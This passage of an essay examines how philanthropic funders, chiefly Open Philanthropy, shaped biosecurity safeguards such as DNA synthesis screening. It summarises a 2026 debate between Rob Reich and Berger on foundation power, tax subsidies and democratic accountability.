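Karnofsky also wanted Open Philanthropy to behave more like a board member than a manager and to defer to grantees on most details. He suspected that many nonprofits were so eager for money that they might "act against their own best interests" if an opinionated funder pushed them. His comments suggest that Open Philanthropy tried to let grantees choose their own tasks, but also that it knew how easily they might follow its wishes without an order.

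On balance, the evidence suggests that nonprofits, companies and officials originated the five safeguards, while the donors shaped the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy had a large part in determining how many people worked on such measures after 2017 and in turning their attention towards the worst possible disasters. It may also have helped to originate the free screening tool, and records from NTI's 2018 project could show whether it did.

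### Foundation power

A donor can have great power over a field without originating any of its ideas. If ten groups have good ideas and one donor chooses which three can hire staff, the donor decides which ideas the public will hear about, even though the groups came up with them. Filippa Lentzos objected to this kind of influence in 2019. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who wrote *Just Giving*, has developed a general argument about it.

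Reich debated the subject with Berger in San Francisco's Bay Area on 9 July 2026. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* is an edited record of the event. (Coefficient Giving helps to fund Asterisk, the magazine that held the debate, although the magazine says it keeps full control of what it publishes.)

Reich defined large-scale philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He argued that because this is a form of power, citizens of a democracy should scrutinize it rather than be automatically grateful for it. In his example, Bill Gates watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich said he also had ideas about education while exercising, but didn't have the money to impose them on a school system.

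He also pointed out that the public helps to pay. American donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income, and Berger agreed that they can donate shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain. Moskovitz gave Good Ventures mostly securities in at least one recent year, so his gifts probably qualified. If taxpayers pay for part of a grant, they have a claim to part of the credit for it and a reason to ask what it was for.

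Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can pay for experiments whose results may not appear for many years, which companies and elected governments do badly. In his view, a successful experiment should then "audition" for public approval. The donor shows the results to a legislature or another public body, which decides whether to adopt them. He warned that the danger of plutocracy grows as donors try to change public policy directly.

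Berger replied that Reich was asking too much of people who give away their own money. He saw a billionaire's giving, like an ordinary person's, as an attempt to act on a personal idea of what is good. He also argued that democracies neglect people who cannot vote in them. People in the countries that most need a malaria vaccine, for example, cannot elect American senators. The same argument could cover future generations, who cannot vote anywhere and would lose the most from an extinction-level pandemic.

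Reich doubted that wanting to do good entitled anyone to tax subsidies and little accountability. He also thought that predictions about events centuries away are largely guesswork. That second criticism applies to the most ambitious estimates of what biosecurity spending is worth, but less to the safeguards themselves, because a government does not need a theory about the distant future to decide that companies should check who is buying the DNA of a dangerous virus.

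Berger is right that majorities can neglect outsiders, which is a reason for somebody to pay for neglected work. But it doesn't justify giving one couple's advisers so much say over which experts do that work. Reich's standard is whether a public body examined the idea and remained free to reject it. That standard is more useful here because dated records can show whether it was met.

Synthesis screening does well by that standard. The Sloan-funded study left the choice to policymakers, and American administrations of both parties have since backed screening. The British guidance also does fairly well, because it followed a public request for evidence and ministers have answered questions about screening in Parliament.

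RAND's help with Biden's order is harder to defend on these grounds. Officials were free to ignore the drafts, but the public learned of RAND's role only after the president had signed the order, and Congress did not vote on it. RAND's advice may have been good, but Reich would object that citizens had no chance to ask who was paying for it while the text could still change.

IBBIS and the Virology Capabilities Test have had less public scrutiny. Companies can adopt a nonprofit's screening standard or cite its test without any legislature reviewing them. That may be the only practical way to begin, because software and AI models change faster than laws. The European Commission's decision to use the virology test in enforcing the AI Act is the closest example so far of the audition Reich describes.
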